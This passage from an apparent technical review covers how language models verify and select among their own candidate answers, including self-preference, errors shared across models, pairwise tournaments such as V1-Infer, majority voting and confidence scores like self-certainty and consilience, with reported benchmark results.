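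Giving the models the relevant facts did not consistently help, but explaining how the facts fit together helped on all three kinds of evidence. The models therefore seem to struggle with combining facts rather than finding them. A strict instruction to confirm every condition made Gemini 3 Flash reject more of the altered claims, but also more true ones.

Liu and colleagues then looked for the same habit in self-verification. GPT-4o-mini checked its own answers to 200 AIME problems and 200 GPQA questions, and a stronger model graded its reasons. By their measure, only 25.6% of the rejections on AIME and 25.3% on GPQA identified the actual mistake. The strict instruction raised these shares to 29.0% and 27.3%.

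GPT-4o-mini often rejected an answer for the wrong reason. This is consistent with partial checking, but the figures could also arise if the problems were too hard for the verifier. The test included no answers by other models, so it cannot show whether a model accepts its own errors more often than those of other models.

### Reasoning that persuades any judge

In self-verification, the verifier often reads the same reasoning that led the generator to its mistake. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) tested how this affects the verdict by showing judges either a final answer alone or the answer with its reasoning. The table shows how many of Qwen3-8B's answers to MATH-500 problems each judge accepted, out of 70 wrong and 70 correct ones.

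| Judge | Wrong answers accepted: answer only → with reasoning | Correct answers accepted: answer only → with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B (the generator) | 37 → 59 | 62 → 70 |
| Qwen3-14B | 24 → 61 | 66 → 70 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52 → 49 | 56 → 68 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 58 → 61 | 70 → 70 |
| GPT-4o | 1 → 6 | 65 → 62 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 49 → 38 | 68 → 55 |

Showing the reasoning made Qwen3-8B accept 22 more of its own wrong answers, but it had an even larger effect on Qwen3-14B, which had not written them. Results on factual questions from Natural Questions also suggest that authorship matters little here. With the reasoning visible, Qwen3-8B accepted 49% of its own wrong answers, whether it checked them in the same conversation or in a fresh prompt, and Qwen3-14B also accepted 49% of them.

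Stronger judges sometimes used the reasoning to find errors. On Natural Questions, seeing the reasoning reduced Claude Sonnet 4.5's false acceptance rate for Qwen3-8B's answers from 29% to 8%. But for DeepSeek-V3.1's answers, it raised Claude's rate from 12% to 63%.

Part of the effect comes from how smoothly the reasoning reads. When Tu and colleagues inserted four true but irrelevant sentences at the start, GPT-4o's overall acceptance rate fell from 49% to 18%, although the final answers stayed the same. All the judges in these experiments gave their verdicts immediately. A verifier that works through the solution first, as in the AIME example, should be less influenced by the reasoning it checks.

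### Errors that different models share

A second model protects against shared errors only if it makes different mistakes. Tan and colleagues found that when Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error on an open-ended question, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time.

The overlap can be much larger on multiple-choice questions. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Kim and colleagues also examined answers from 349 models, mostly to questions with ten options. When two models were both wrong, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance. The format probably explains part of the contrast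 with Tan and colleagues' result, because multiple-choice questions offer only a few ways to be wrong. Tan and colleagues also counted only errors that the second model repeated in every sample.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two verifiers accept the same false claim. If their false acceptance rates are b₁ and b₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, both accept it with probability

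b₁b₂ + ρ√(b₁(1 − b₁)b₂(1 − b₂)).

Suppose two verifiers each accept 20% of false claims, and their errors have a correlation of 0.36. Then 9.8% of false claims get past both. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%. Halving the second verifier's error rate while keeping the correlation at 0.36 reduces it to 6.3%.

Gorbett and colleagues found a similar pattern in 15 open models with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters. They used simple classifiers to label claims as true or false from each model's internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second type of classifier, the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Neither model in a pair had written the claims, so these figures do not include cases where a model accepts its own error.

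Tan and colleagues' results also suggest that a verifier's size matters more than its family. They trained similar classifiers to detect Qwen2.5-7B's self-consistent errors on science questions. A classifier that used Qwen2.5-7B's own activity ranked a correct answer above a wrong one 82.5% of the time. Using activity from a larger model raised this to 86.9% for Qwen2.5-72B and 87.4% for Llama 3.1 70B, while 3-billion-parameter models from either series gave 81%.

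### Why MATH-500 showed so little self-preference

All six models that Jin and colleagues tested accepted their own errors more readily, but Roytburg and colleagues found that most judges on MATH-500 did not favour their own wrong answers over those of other models. The results are compatible because the experiments measured different things.

Roytburg and colleagues used only problems that the judge had got wrong. On these problems, a judge that repeats its mistake need not favour its own answers over other models' answers, because those may contain the same mistake. Jin and colleagues included some wrong answers from other models to questions that the verifier had answered correctly, which makes those answers easier for it to reject. Their statistical model allows for differences in how each verifier handles each question, but it may not fully correct for this.

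The judges also had different tasks. The MATH-500 judges compared a wrong answer with a correct one, so they could see where the two disagreed, much as in MirageCheck's contrast step. The medical verifiers saw one answer at a time, which is closer to most self-verification.

Mathematics may also be a favourable case, because a verifier can recalculate a step but cannot check its reading of an X-ray or its recall of a fact in the same way. On MMLU, which depends more on recall, seven of the 11 judges that Roytburg and colleagues tested kept a statistically significant excess. Pombal and colleagues found a smaller effect in medical conversations, where GPT-5 accepted its own failures 1.3 to 1.5 times as often as another strong model's on criteria that both models' responses had failed.

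Researchers could separate shared error from self-preference in mathematics by having several models judge their own and each other's answers to problems they all got wrong. They would need to compare answers that contain the verifier's own mistake with answers that contain a different one. If a verifier accepted its own mistake equally often no matter which model wrote the answer, shared error would be enough to explain the result. If it accepted the mistake more often in its own answers, something about its own text would also be influencing the verdict.

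## Scoring answers one at a time, in pairs or many times over

A judge that sees a wrong answer beside a correct one can look for the point where they diverge, which is impossible when it sees only one answer. Developers can choose how answers are scored without changing the model. The table compares the common scoring methods and the number of model calls each needs for 16 candidates.

| Form of check | What the model receives | What comes out | Calls for 16 candidates |
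|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | The problem and one answer | A verdict | 16 |
| Score | The problem and one answer | A number, such as 1 to 10 | 16 |
| Repeated verdicts (50 each) | The problem and one answer | The share of favourable verdicts | 800 |
| All pairs | The problem and two answers | A winner, or a score for each | 120 |
| Tournament | The problem and two answers | A winner, or a score for each | 16 to 48 |
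| Choice from a list | The problem and all the answers | One answer | 1 |

Some calls take more compute than others, because a prompt with two solutions is longer and the model may reason at length before each verdict. Comparing every pair of N candidates takes N(N − 1)/2 calls, which is a manageable 120 for 16 candidates but 19,900 for 200.

### A verdict on each answer, or one choice from a list

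*SETS* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested two of these forms against a majority vote. The first was a yes-or-no check. For mathematics, its prompt contained the problem and the final answer but not the reasoning. The model had to list the problem's conditions, check the answer against each one and finish with a verdict. The system then took a majority vote among the accepted answers. In the second form, the model picked the best answer from a single prompt listing all the samples.

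The paper's own method, SETS, adds revision. When the model rejects one of its answers, it writes a new one with the old answer and its own criticism in the prompt, up to three times per sample. A majority vote then decides among the final answers.

In one example, the problem was to find the smallest positive multiple of 30 whose digits are all 0 or 2. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 202,020. When it checked this number in a fresh prompt, it confirmed the digits and the divisibility, then tried smaller numbers and found that 2,220 also qualifies. It rejected 202,020, and the revised answer was 2,220.

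The table shows Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy on 60 AIME problems, MATH-500, LiveBench logic puzzles and Trip Planning, where the model must plan a route through several cities that meets a list of constraints.

| Gemini 1.5 Pro | AIME 2024–2025 | MATH-500 | LiveBench Reasoning | Trip Planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote over 100 samples | 32.2% | 87.8% | 52.2% | 49.9% |
| Yes-or-no check of 50 samples, then vote | 28.3% | 88.7% | 58.7% | 60.6% |
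| Choice from a list of 100 samples | 8.9% | 75.9% | 47.3% | 40.8% |
| SETS with 20 samples | 33.3% | 89.3% | 60.7% | 68.5% |

Choosing from a long list did worst on all four benchmarks. On AIME and MATH-500, it scored below a single answer at temperature 0, which got 23.3% and 83.2%. The yes-or-no check helped most on Trip Planning, where the model can go through the constraints one by one. On AIME, the yes-or-no check did worse than the vote, and SETS beat the vote by less than one problem.

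The AIME verdicts were informative, though. In a separate test with one answer per problem, the published figures imply that Gemini 1.5 Pro accepted 10 of its 14 correct answers and 13 of its 46 wrong ones. One reason filtering still didn't beat the vote may be that half the calls went to checking instead of sampling. The acceptance rates also combine easier and harder problems, so the correct answers that the model accepted may come mostly from the easier ones, which the vote gets right anyway.

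### Fifty verdicts, then a direct comparison

After averaging 50 verdicts per solution, Zhao and colleagues' method compares the three highest-scoring candidates in pairs if they are within five percentage points of each other and disagree on the final answer. The AIME problem with the answer 601 did not need this step. For each pair, the model finds where the two solutions diverge and decides which side is right. It repeats each comparison 100 times, and the candidate that wins the most matchups is the final choice. Comparing three candidates takes 300 extra calls, which is few compared with the 10,000 verdicts on 200 solutions.

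| Gemini 1.5 Pro, problems solved | Majority vote | Verdicts only | Verdicts and comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, second exam (of 15) | 4 | 7 | 8 |
| MATH (of 500) | 460 | 457 | 467 |
| LiveBench Math (of 200) | 118 | 125 | 135 |
| LiveBench Reasoning (of 140) | 75 | 94 | 97 |

These results come from single runs of a 2024 model. On MATH, the verdicts alone did slightly worse than the vote. The three highest-scoring candidates for a problem averaged nearly 90%, so the verdicts hardly separated them, and the whole gain came from the comparisons. On AIME, checking must have found the correct answer to at least four problems that the vote got wrong. The vote did better on one group of LiveBench olympiad questions, getting 11 of 44 right against 10, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to an unusual question format.

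Zhao and colleagues found that selection became more accurate as the pool of candidate solutions grew, even though a larger pool contains more wrong solutions that might score well. They kept the number of checks per solution at 50 and measured accuracy on questions that the majority vote got wrong but for which the pool contained at least one correct answer. They call the effect *implicit scaling* and explain it by the quality of the arguments. A correct answer can come with a careless argument that the verifier marks down, and a larger pool is more likely to include a correct solution that is also well argued. Cobbe and colleagues, however, saw accuracy fall beyond about 400 samples.

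The wording of the check made a modest difference. Zhao and colleagues tested their prompt on 120 solutions to six AIME problems, setting the acceptance threshold so that correct and wrong solutions were misjudged about equally often. Gemini 1.5 Pro misjudged 7% of each. Without the instruction to rewrite each solution as a theorem with proofs, it misjudged 11% of correct solutions and 12% of wrong ones. When it checked pieces of a solution in separate conversations, the rates were 11% and 14%. On 1,080 solutions to harder MATH problems, removing the rewriting instruction raised the error rates by only one or two percentage points.

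Much of the benefit disappeared when a cheaper model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, judged Gemini 1.5 Pro's solutions. The system solved seven AIME problems but only 456 MATH problems, four fewer than the vote.

### What a comparison can and cannot correct

A model that scores answers in separate prompts may be stricter in one prompt than in another. We can write each score as r = q + c, where q is the score the answer deserves and c is the strictness or leniency of that call. The difference between two separately scored answers is then

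r₁ − r₂ = (q₁ − q₂) + (c₁ − c₂).

Suppose one answer deserves 8 and another 6, and separate calls score them. If a strict call takes 2 points off the first and a lenient call adds 1 to the second, the scores are 6 and 7, so the worse answer gets the higher score. When one call scores both answers, its strictness or leniency shifts both scores by the same amount. The scores may be 6 and 4, or 9 and 7, but the order is right. Averaging many separate scores for each answer also reduces this noise, but it takes more calls.

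Scores given one at a time can also cluster at the top of the scale. *V1* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a programming problem for which Qwen3-4B-Instruct wrote 16 programs, 14 of them correct. When the model scored them one at a time, it gave 15 of them 10 out of 10, including one of the two wrong ones. That wrong program came first in the list, so the system returned it. When the same model compared the programs in pairs, both wrong ones ended up at the bottom.

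Comparing two answers does not help the model find an error that both share. In the AIME problem, two solutions that stop at (100, 100, 100) give the answer 1, so comparing them does not point to the missing triples. If another solution gives 601, the model can test the triples in dispute. But if the model has misread the problem, it may prefer the solution with the same misreading.

Zhao and colleagues also used their collection of difficult cases to test comparison. They gave each model one correct and one wrong solution, with a prompt stating that at least one was correct. GPT-4o chose correctly 43.2% of the time, which is worse than guessing, compared with 56.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 84.5% for the reasoning model o1-preview. A majority vote over five comparisons raised o1-preview to 92% but lowered GPT-4o to 35.4%, because repetition strengthens whichever way a model already leans.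 All these models are old, but a model clearly still needs the ability to judge answers when it sees them side by side.

Comparing answers in pairs can also introduce errors. For one software issue, Gemini 2.5 Flash compared its own patches and chose a long one that changed two files over a short one that fixed the problem. Singh and colleagues suggest that the longer patch looked more thorough. Models may also favour an answer because of its position in the pair, so some methods show each pair in both orders, which doubles the number of model calls.

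### V1-Infer, a tournament with weighted wins

Singh and colleagues designed a method called V1-Infer to get most of the benefit of pairing without comparing every pair. In each comparison, the model rates both answers from 1 to 10. The higher rating wins, and the size of the gap determines the weight of the result:

w = max(|r₁ − r₂| / 9, 0.1).

A win by 9 to 3 has a weight of 0.67, while a win by 6 to 5 has a weight of only 0.11. The minimum of 0.1 ensures that a tie still counts for something. Each candidate's score is its weighted win rate,

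μ = (sum of w × v) / (sum of w),

where the sums run over its comparisons and v is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss.

The *coverage phase* ensures that every candidate meets at least two opponents. The first pairs are random. The program then pairs each candidate that has met fewer than two opponents with the closest-scoring candidate it has not met. The *Swiss phase* is named after a type of chess tournament in which players meet others with similar results. The program sorts the candidates by score and pairs near neighbours, preferring opponents that have not met. It repeats this until it has used up its budget, which Singh and colleagues set at one, two or three comparisons per candidate. Close pairs are the most informative because their results are harder to predict than those between a strong candidate and a weak one, which the strong candidate will probably win.

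Here is an invented example with four candidates, A to D, and six comparisons.

| Phase | Pair | Ratings | Winner | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage, round 1 | A and B | 8, 5 | A | 3/9 |
| | C and D | 6, 7 | D | 1/9 |
| Coverage, round 2 | A and D | 7, 4 | A | 3/9 |
| | B and C | 3, 9 | C | 6/9 |
| Swiss, round 3 | A and C | 3, 9 | C | 6/9 |
| | B and D | 4, 6 | D | 2/9 |

After round 1, A and D have a score of 1 and B and C have 0, so round 2 pairs A with D and B with C. After round 2, A still has 1, and C has (6/9) / (6/9 + 1/9) = 0.86 because its narrow loss has little weight. D has 0.25 and B has 0. The Swiss phase pairs the two leaders, A and C, and pairs D with B. The final scores are 0.92 for C, 0.50 for A and for D, and 0 for B, so the system returns C.

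A plain count of wins would have left A, C and D tied with two each. Weighting wins by the model's confidence breaks the tie, but it would also have made C's two clear wins count more if they had been confident mistakes. With four candidates, six comparisons cover every pair, so the tournament saves nothing, but with 16 it uses at most 48 comparisons instead of the 120 needed to cover every pair.

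### Finer scores

A model can give two answers the same rating even when both are in one prompt. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash compare AI agents' attempts at tasks from Terminal-Bench, which agents solve by typing commands. With ordinary scores, 26.7% of the comparisons ended in a tie.

Kwok and colleagues' remedy is to average all the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each before it writes one. An ordinary judge keeps only the score it outputs. Suppose a model assigns a 90% chance to a 5 and a 10% chance to a 4 for one answer, and 60% and 40% for another. An ordinary judge that outputs the most probable score gives both answers a 5, while the weighted averages are 4.9 and 4.6. Kwok and colleagues use a scale with 20 levels and average the result over repeated evaluations and several separate criteria.

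Weighted averages produced no ties. A single evaluation ranked the correct attempt above the wrong one 74.7% of the time, about as often as the average of 16 ordinary scores. Sixteen evaluations raised this only to 77.5%, since repetition doesn't correct persistent mistakes. Splitting the question into three criteria (whether the attempt met the requirements, produced the right output and ran without errors) gave 78.3%, compared with 75.2–76.4% for any single criterion.

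Finer scores break ties, but sometimes in favour of the wrong answer. Kwok and colleagues had the model compare one pair of attempts 100 times. The ordinary judge, using a five-point scale, picked the correct attempt 12 times, tied 88 times and never picked the wrong one. The weighted average on the 20-level scale was right 77 times and wrong 23 times. Tossing a coin to break the ordinary judge's ties would give only about 56 correct choices, so the probabilities contain extra information.

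The method needs token probabilities, which the public interfaces of some models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, do not provide. It is also mostly untested as self-verification, because Kwok and colleagues usually had one model judge another's work. In their main coding test, Gemini 2.5 Flash chose among five attempts by GPT-5.5 at each Terminal-Bench task. This raised the share of solved tasks from 83.1% to 86.5%, a gain of three tasks out of 89.

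### Results on AIME and HMMT

HMMT is a contest for high-school students run by students at Harvard and MIT. On problems from the 2025 contest, with 16 candidate answers per problem, V1-Infer beat scoring answers one at a time by 10.0 points for GPT-OSS-20B and 6.7 points for Qwen3-4B-Instruct. On a set of 30 problems, these are differences of three and two problems.

Kwok and colleagues compared the methods on both contests, without stating which models they used.

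| Method and number of checks for N candidates | AIME | HMMT |
|---|---|---|
| One answer, no check | 71.5% | 52.0% |
| Scores one at a time, N | 83.3% | 63.5% |
| V1-Infer, 3N | 86.0% | 73.3% |
| LLM-as-a-Verifier, 2N | 90.0% | 73.3% |

Comparing answers in pairs again did better than scoring them separately, by a wide margin on HMMT and a small one on AIME. These results favour pairs in mathematics, but neither paper compares its method with a majority vote on these problems. A vote requires no checking, so the results don't establish that either method is worth the extra computation.

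*LLM-as-an-Improver* (Tomihari and Ichikawa, 2026) applied the method of Kwok and colleagues with the same model as generator and verifier. With three candidates per problem, the method raised Gemma 4 31B's score on AIME 2025 from 73.3% to 76.7%, a difference of one problem, and left Qwen3-32B's at 23.3%. This is a weak test, because so few candidates give a verifier little to choose from.

Singh and colleagues also used their tournament inside *recursive self-aggregation*, in which a model repeatedly merges several of its solutions into a new one. Merging can lose a correct solution that only one candidate contains. On AIME 2025, they used the tournament to keep the best eight of 16 solutions after every second round of merging. With one of their open models, accuracy reached 93.3%, sooner than merging alone reached a similar level. When they selected solutions by scoring each one separately,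 accuracy rose more slowly than with merging alone.

### Results on code

Voting is difficult in programming because two correct programs rarely have identical text, so a good judge is more valuable there. With 16 candidates, V1-Infer raised GPT-OSS-20B's score on the CodeContests benchmark to 73.3%, from 66.1% when each candidate was scored separately, and Qwen3-4B-Instruct's to 46.1% from 39.4%. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software issues, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote eight patches per issue and judged them without running any code. The first patch resolved 26.3% of the issues, the patch with the highest separate score resolved 28.3%, and the tournament winner resolved 33.3%.

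Part of this advantage may come from repetition. In a tournament with three comparisons per candidate, each candidate receives six ratings on average, while separate scoring gives it one. Singh and colleagues matched the total number of calls in one experiment. With 64 calls per problem, Qwen3-4B-Instruct averaged about 45% on the coding benchmarks with the tournament and 33% with separate scores. But the separate-scoring system used its extra calls on 32 candidates instead of 16, still with one score each. A fairer test would average several separate scores for each of the same 16 candidates.

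Comparing answers in pairs mattered more than how the pairs were chosen. On 131 problems from LiveCodeBench, GPT-OSS-20B scored 76.3% with V1-Infer and 72.5% with the same number of random pairs, a difference of 3.8 points, or five problems. Slides by Singh and colleagues give a larger gap of 6.1 points.

Most of the benefit also comes from the first few comparisons. Kwok and colleagues tested tournaments on 20 attempts per Terminal-Bench task, where a single attempt succeeded 52.6% of the time. V1-Infer reached 64.6% with about one comparison per candidate and 65.6% with three, while comparing all pairs gave 67.4%. Kwok and colleagues' own tournament reached 67.1% with about a quarter fewer comparisons than comparing all pairs. It first arranges the candidates in a ring, so that each appears once in the first position and once in the second, then compares every candidate with the few that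 did best.

### When every candidate is wrong

No way of scoring can find a correct answer that the pool does not contain. Tomihari and Ichikawa therefore use the verifier's comments to write new candidates. One model does all the work in their method, *Verify–Repair–Reselect*:

1. It derives a list of requirements from the problem, judges each candidate against them and picks a winner.
2. If every candidate scores poorly, or if at least three judgements remain unresolved, it writes three more. One repairs the winner, one repairs the runner-up, and one tries a new approach.
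3. The system discards duplicates and invalid candidates, then the model chooses among the old winner and the new candidates that are left.

In one programming task, a program can merge two neighbouring numbers into their sum if the left one is no larger than the right, and must find the largest number it can make. For 2, 3, 7, 9, 3 the best result is 21, which requires merging 7 with 9 before merging it with the numbers to its left. All five initial programs worked from left to right, merged 2, 3 and 7 into 12, and then could not merge 12 with 9 because 12 is larger. The judge could see that they failed a public example. The repaired program worked from right to left and was correct.

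All five of Gemma 4 31B's programs were wrong on 117 LiveCodeBench problems, and the method solved 18 of these. For Qwen3-32B, it solved 7 of 215. Overall accuracy rose less. Compared with choosing among the original five programs by the method of Kwok and colleagues, it rose from 87.6% to 88.9% for Gemma and from 78.6% to 79.5% for Qwen. Gemma also ended with a wrong program on 18 problems for which the original five included a correct one, so it solved only as many problems in total as a perfect choice from those five would have.

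These recoveries relied on public tests as well as self-verification. The verifier saw the test results, and the system discarded any new program that failed a test. The mathematics problems had no such tests. Compared with selection alone, the method left both models' scores unchanged on AIME 2025. On MATH-500, it raised Gemma's score by 0.4 points (two of the 500 problems) and lowered Qwen's by 0.6 (three problems). The repair step also starts only if the model has low confidence in its candidates. If they all contain an error that the model fails to detect, it may accept one with high confidence and never try another approach.

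## Choosing by vote or by confidence without a check

A system can also choose among samples without asking a model to judge them. This *verifier-free selection* relies either on how often each final answer occurs or on the probabilities the model assigned to its tokens as it generated them. Sampling already produces both signals, so using them takes almost no extra computation, and a separate check is worth running only if it works better.

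### When a vote succeeds

Suppose ten samples give the answers 12, 12, 12, 7, 7, 9, 9, 15, 20 and 31, and the correct answer is 12. The correct answer wins with three votes because the seven wrong answers are scattered. If four of the wrong samples had agreed on 7, then 7 would have won by four votes to three. A vote can therefore succeed when most samples are wrong, as long as no single wrong answer is as common as the correct one.

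More samples make the most common answer more likely to win the vote, whether or not it is correct. The table shows this for two problems on which a model gives only two different answers. Each sample has a 60% chance of being correct on the first problem and a 40% chance on the second.

| Samples | First problem: vote correct | Second problem: vote correct | Second problem: at least one sample correct |
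|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 40% |
| 5 | 68% | 32% | 92% |
| 25 | 85% | 15% | over 99.9% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% | over 99.9% |

With 101 samples of the second problem, the correct answer is almost certainly among them but almost certainly loses the vote. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) shows more generally that, as the number of samples grows, the accuracy of the vote on a problem approaches 100% if the model's most common answer is correct and 0% if it is wrong. Accuracy on a benchmark therefore approaches the share of problems where the most common answer is correct.

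The average accuracy over the two problems in the table stays at 50% throughout because the gain on one cancels the loss on the other. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, found a similar pattern on the 198 questions of the GPQA Diamond subset, with 64 samples per question. Compared with a single sample, voting lowered the expected accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B on 56.6% of the questions and that of Llama 3 8B on 65.7%. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama. Many of the losses must have been small, because a question that the model answers correctly 3% of the time can lose at most three percentage points. The largest loss was 47 points, while a few questions gained as much as 66 or 70.

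Even when the samples agreed strongly, the vote was often wrong. On the questions where they agreed most, Qwen's most common answer was correct 52.5% of the time, and Llama's was correct only 28.6% of the time, barely better than guessing among four options. Bahuguna also tested a rule that draws eight samples, stops if at least six agree, and otherwise votes over 64 samples. For Qwen, the rule scored 36.8%, almost the same as always voting over 64, and used 37% fewer samples.

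When a model reasons before answering, its wrong answers can agree more often. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, collected 74,944 samples on five benchmarks from the same models with reasoning mode on and off. In all ten comparisons, two randomly chosen wrong answers to a problem were more likely to match with reasoning on. The effect on overall accuracy was limited, because reasoning also cut by a factor of 2.7 the number of problems on which a vote could change the outcome.

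### Reading confidence off the probabilities

The simplest measure of confidence is the *average log-likelihood* of an answer, the average log-probability of its tokens, which is highest when perplexity is lowest. A plain sum would favour short answers because every token adds a negative number. Averaging removes this advantage but favours predictable text, which may be repetitive or useless. Kang, Zhao and Song (2025) applied this measure to Llama 3.1 8B in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty* and found that it gave high scores to outputs that never reached an answer, often because the model had repeated itself.

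Kang and colleagues proposed *self-certainty*, which uses the probabilities of all V tokens in the model's vocabulary at each step. For an answer with n tokens, it equals

−(1/nV) × sum of log(V × p(j)), taken over every step and every token j in the vocabulary.

The result is zero if the model gives all tokens the same probability, and it rises as the probabilities become more uneven. Suppose the vocabulary has only four tokens, and the model writes one that had a probability of 0.7. If the other three had 0.1 each, the step scores 0.43. If one of them had 0.298 and the other two 0.001 each, it scores 2.46. The log-likelihood is −0.36 in both cases. Self-certainty can therefore be high when the model gives most of the vocabulary almost no probability, even if two tokens are still plausible.

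Self-certainty did not favour longer answers in these tests, but it was worse than a vote. With 64 samples per problem on MATH, the answer with the highest self-certainty was correct 56.7% of the time, compared with 49.1% for the first usable answer and 63.4% for a majority vote. Kang and colleagues then used self-certainty to weight the votes. They ranked the N samples from most to least certain and gave the sample at rank r

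(N − r + 1)^p votes,

where p controls how much the ranking matters. With p = 0 this is an ordinary vote. The best setting, p = 1.2, raised accuracy to 64.1%, but p = 2 lowered it to 60.0%.

*Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking* (2026) explains why a score can work better as a weight than as the only basis for choosing. Picking the highest score exposes the system to outliers, and a larger pool contains more of them. In a weighted vote, an outlier adds only its own weight, and scattered wrong answers still lose to a correct answer that many samples share.

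Althoubi's broader test makes even the small benefit of weighting doubtful. None of 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark beat an ordinary vote by a statistically significant margin after correction for the number of tests. The weighted and ordinary votes chose the same answer 98.5% of the time, and when they differed, the weighted vote was right in 56.3% of cases. Even if the ordinary vote had been wrong every time they differed, weighting would have raised accuracy by less than one percentage point. A higher log-likelihood for the final answer, a measure of confidence, predicted a correct answer with reasoning off but a wrong one with reasoning on.

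Bahuguna measured how strongly Qwen2.5-7B preferred the letter of its chosen option to the next best letter when writing its answer. Even in samples that disagreed with the most common answer, this margin was typically at least 700 million to one, presumably because the reasoning had already settled the choice. Across the whole benchmark, correct samples had a large margin slightly more often than wrong ones, by 5.9 percentage points, but there was no clear difference between correct and wrong answers to the same question. Confidence can therefore help to tell easy questions from hard ones without helping to choose between answers to any one question.

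### Penalising certainty at the start

On hard problems, a model can be more confident in its wrong answers than in its correct ones. *Consilience for Verifier-Free Test-Time Scaling* (Kong, Hui and colleagues, 2026) measures confidence at each step as the negative average log-probability of the five most likely tokens. This number is high when one token has nearly all the probability and the other four are very unlikely. On LiveCodeBench, correct programs by gpt-oss-120b had higher average confidence than wrong ones. But on problems that the model solved less than 20% of the time, wrong programs averaged 9.03 and correct ones 8.79. The scores of the wrong programs also had a long upper tail, so a rule that picks the highest score will often pick one of these wrong programs.

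Kong and colleagues attribute the reversal to commitment at the start. On a hard problem, a model that is certain from the beginning may have settled on one approach without considering others, while certainty at the end may be the result of careful reasoning. Their score, which they call *consilience*, is

S = C_final − α × C_initial.

C_initial and C_final are the average confidence in the first and last parts of the reasoning. The main version skips the first 5% of the text, uses 20% of the text for each part, and sets α to 3. If confidence rises from 8 to 12 in one solution and from 10 to 13 in another, the second is more confident at both points, but the first scores higher (−12 compared with −17).

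The table shows the accuracy of the selected answer with 64 samples per problem. The last row uses the whole output instead of the reasoning alone.

| Model and benchmark | One sample | Highest average confidence | Consilience |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, LiveCodeBench | 65.7% | 64.5% | 69.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b, LiveCodeBench | 80.2% | 79.0% | 81.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, LiveCodeBench | 47.8% | 54.9% | 54.0% |
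| Qwen3-Next 80B, LiveCodeBench | 55.3% | 53.2% | 58.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b, HMMT 2025 | 76.5% | 68.0% | 78.0% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B, HMMT 2025 | 52.6% | 45.3% | 52.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b, GPQA Diamond | 71.8% | 71.7% | 72.0% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B, GPQA Diamond | 60.5% | 57.8% | 65.2% |

In seven of the eight settings, choosing the sample with the highest average confidence did worse than taking a single sample. Consilience did better than a single sample in seven settings, though sometimes by very little. Kong and colleagues chose α and the 20% windows using Qwen3-Next's results on LiveCodeBench, so the result for that model and benchmark is not an independent test. The main comparison leaves out a majority vote, which would be possible on HMMT and GPQA.

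Consilience helped on medium and hard problems. When Kong and colleagues divided LiveCodeBench into thirds by difficulty, choosing by consilience instead of average confidence raised gpt-oss-120b's accuracy from 74.9% to 88.6% on the middle third and from 13.4% to 17.2% on the hardest. Both methods were almost always right on the easiest third. On problems solved less than 20% of the time, average confidence was no better than guessing, while consilience ranked a correct answer above a wrong one in 61–62% of comparisons, which makes it a useful but weak signal. These results are consistent with the idea that successful solutions begin by exploring, but low confidence at the start does not prove that the model was considering alternatives.

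Consilience is most useful for code, where voting is difficult. On SWE-bench Verified, Kong and colleagues used it to choose among 32 candidates whenever an agent was about to make a large edit. The share of resolved issues rose from 23.0% to 26.9% for gpt-oss-120b and from 65.3% to 67.3% for Qwen3-Coder-Next. The Qwen run took 18 hours instead of 8.

### Asking the model or reading its probabilities

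Self-verification needs a second prompt, so it should add information that the model's probabilities lack. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) compares self-verification with those probabilities on multiple-choice questions from ARC-Challenge, which covers school science, and TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. Phalod took the option whose text had the highest average log-likelihood as the model's answer, then showed the same model that answer, asked whether it was correct, and recorded the probability of "True".

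The alternative that needs less compute adds up the log-likelihoods of each option's tokens, converts the sums into probabilities, and uses the highest as the confidence. The table shows how often each method gave a correct answer more confidence than a wrong one, where guessing would give 50%.

| Model | ARC-Challenge: asked | ARC-Challenge: summed | TruthfulQA: asked | TruthfulQA: summed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
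| Qwen2.5-7B | 88.6% | 75.3% | 66.7% | 74.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 76.5% | 69.3% | 54.8% | 63.4% |
| Phi-2 | 75.9% | 69.3% | 60.8% | 65.9% |
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 52.5% | 53.7% | 36.3% | 50.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 46.3% | 53.3% | 49.4% | 57.8% |

Asking the model worked better for three models on ARC-Challenge, while the summed log-likelihood worked better for all five on TruthfulQA. This may be because a model that has learned a misconception will probably also rate it as correct when asked. Phalod suggests a similar explanation but notes that the benchmarks also differ in other ways.

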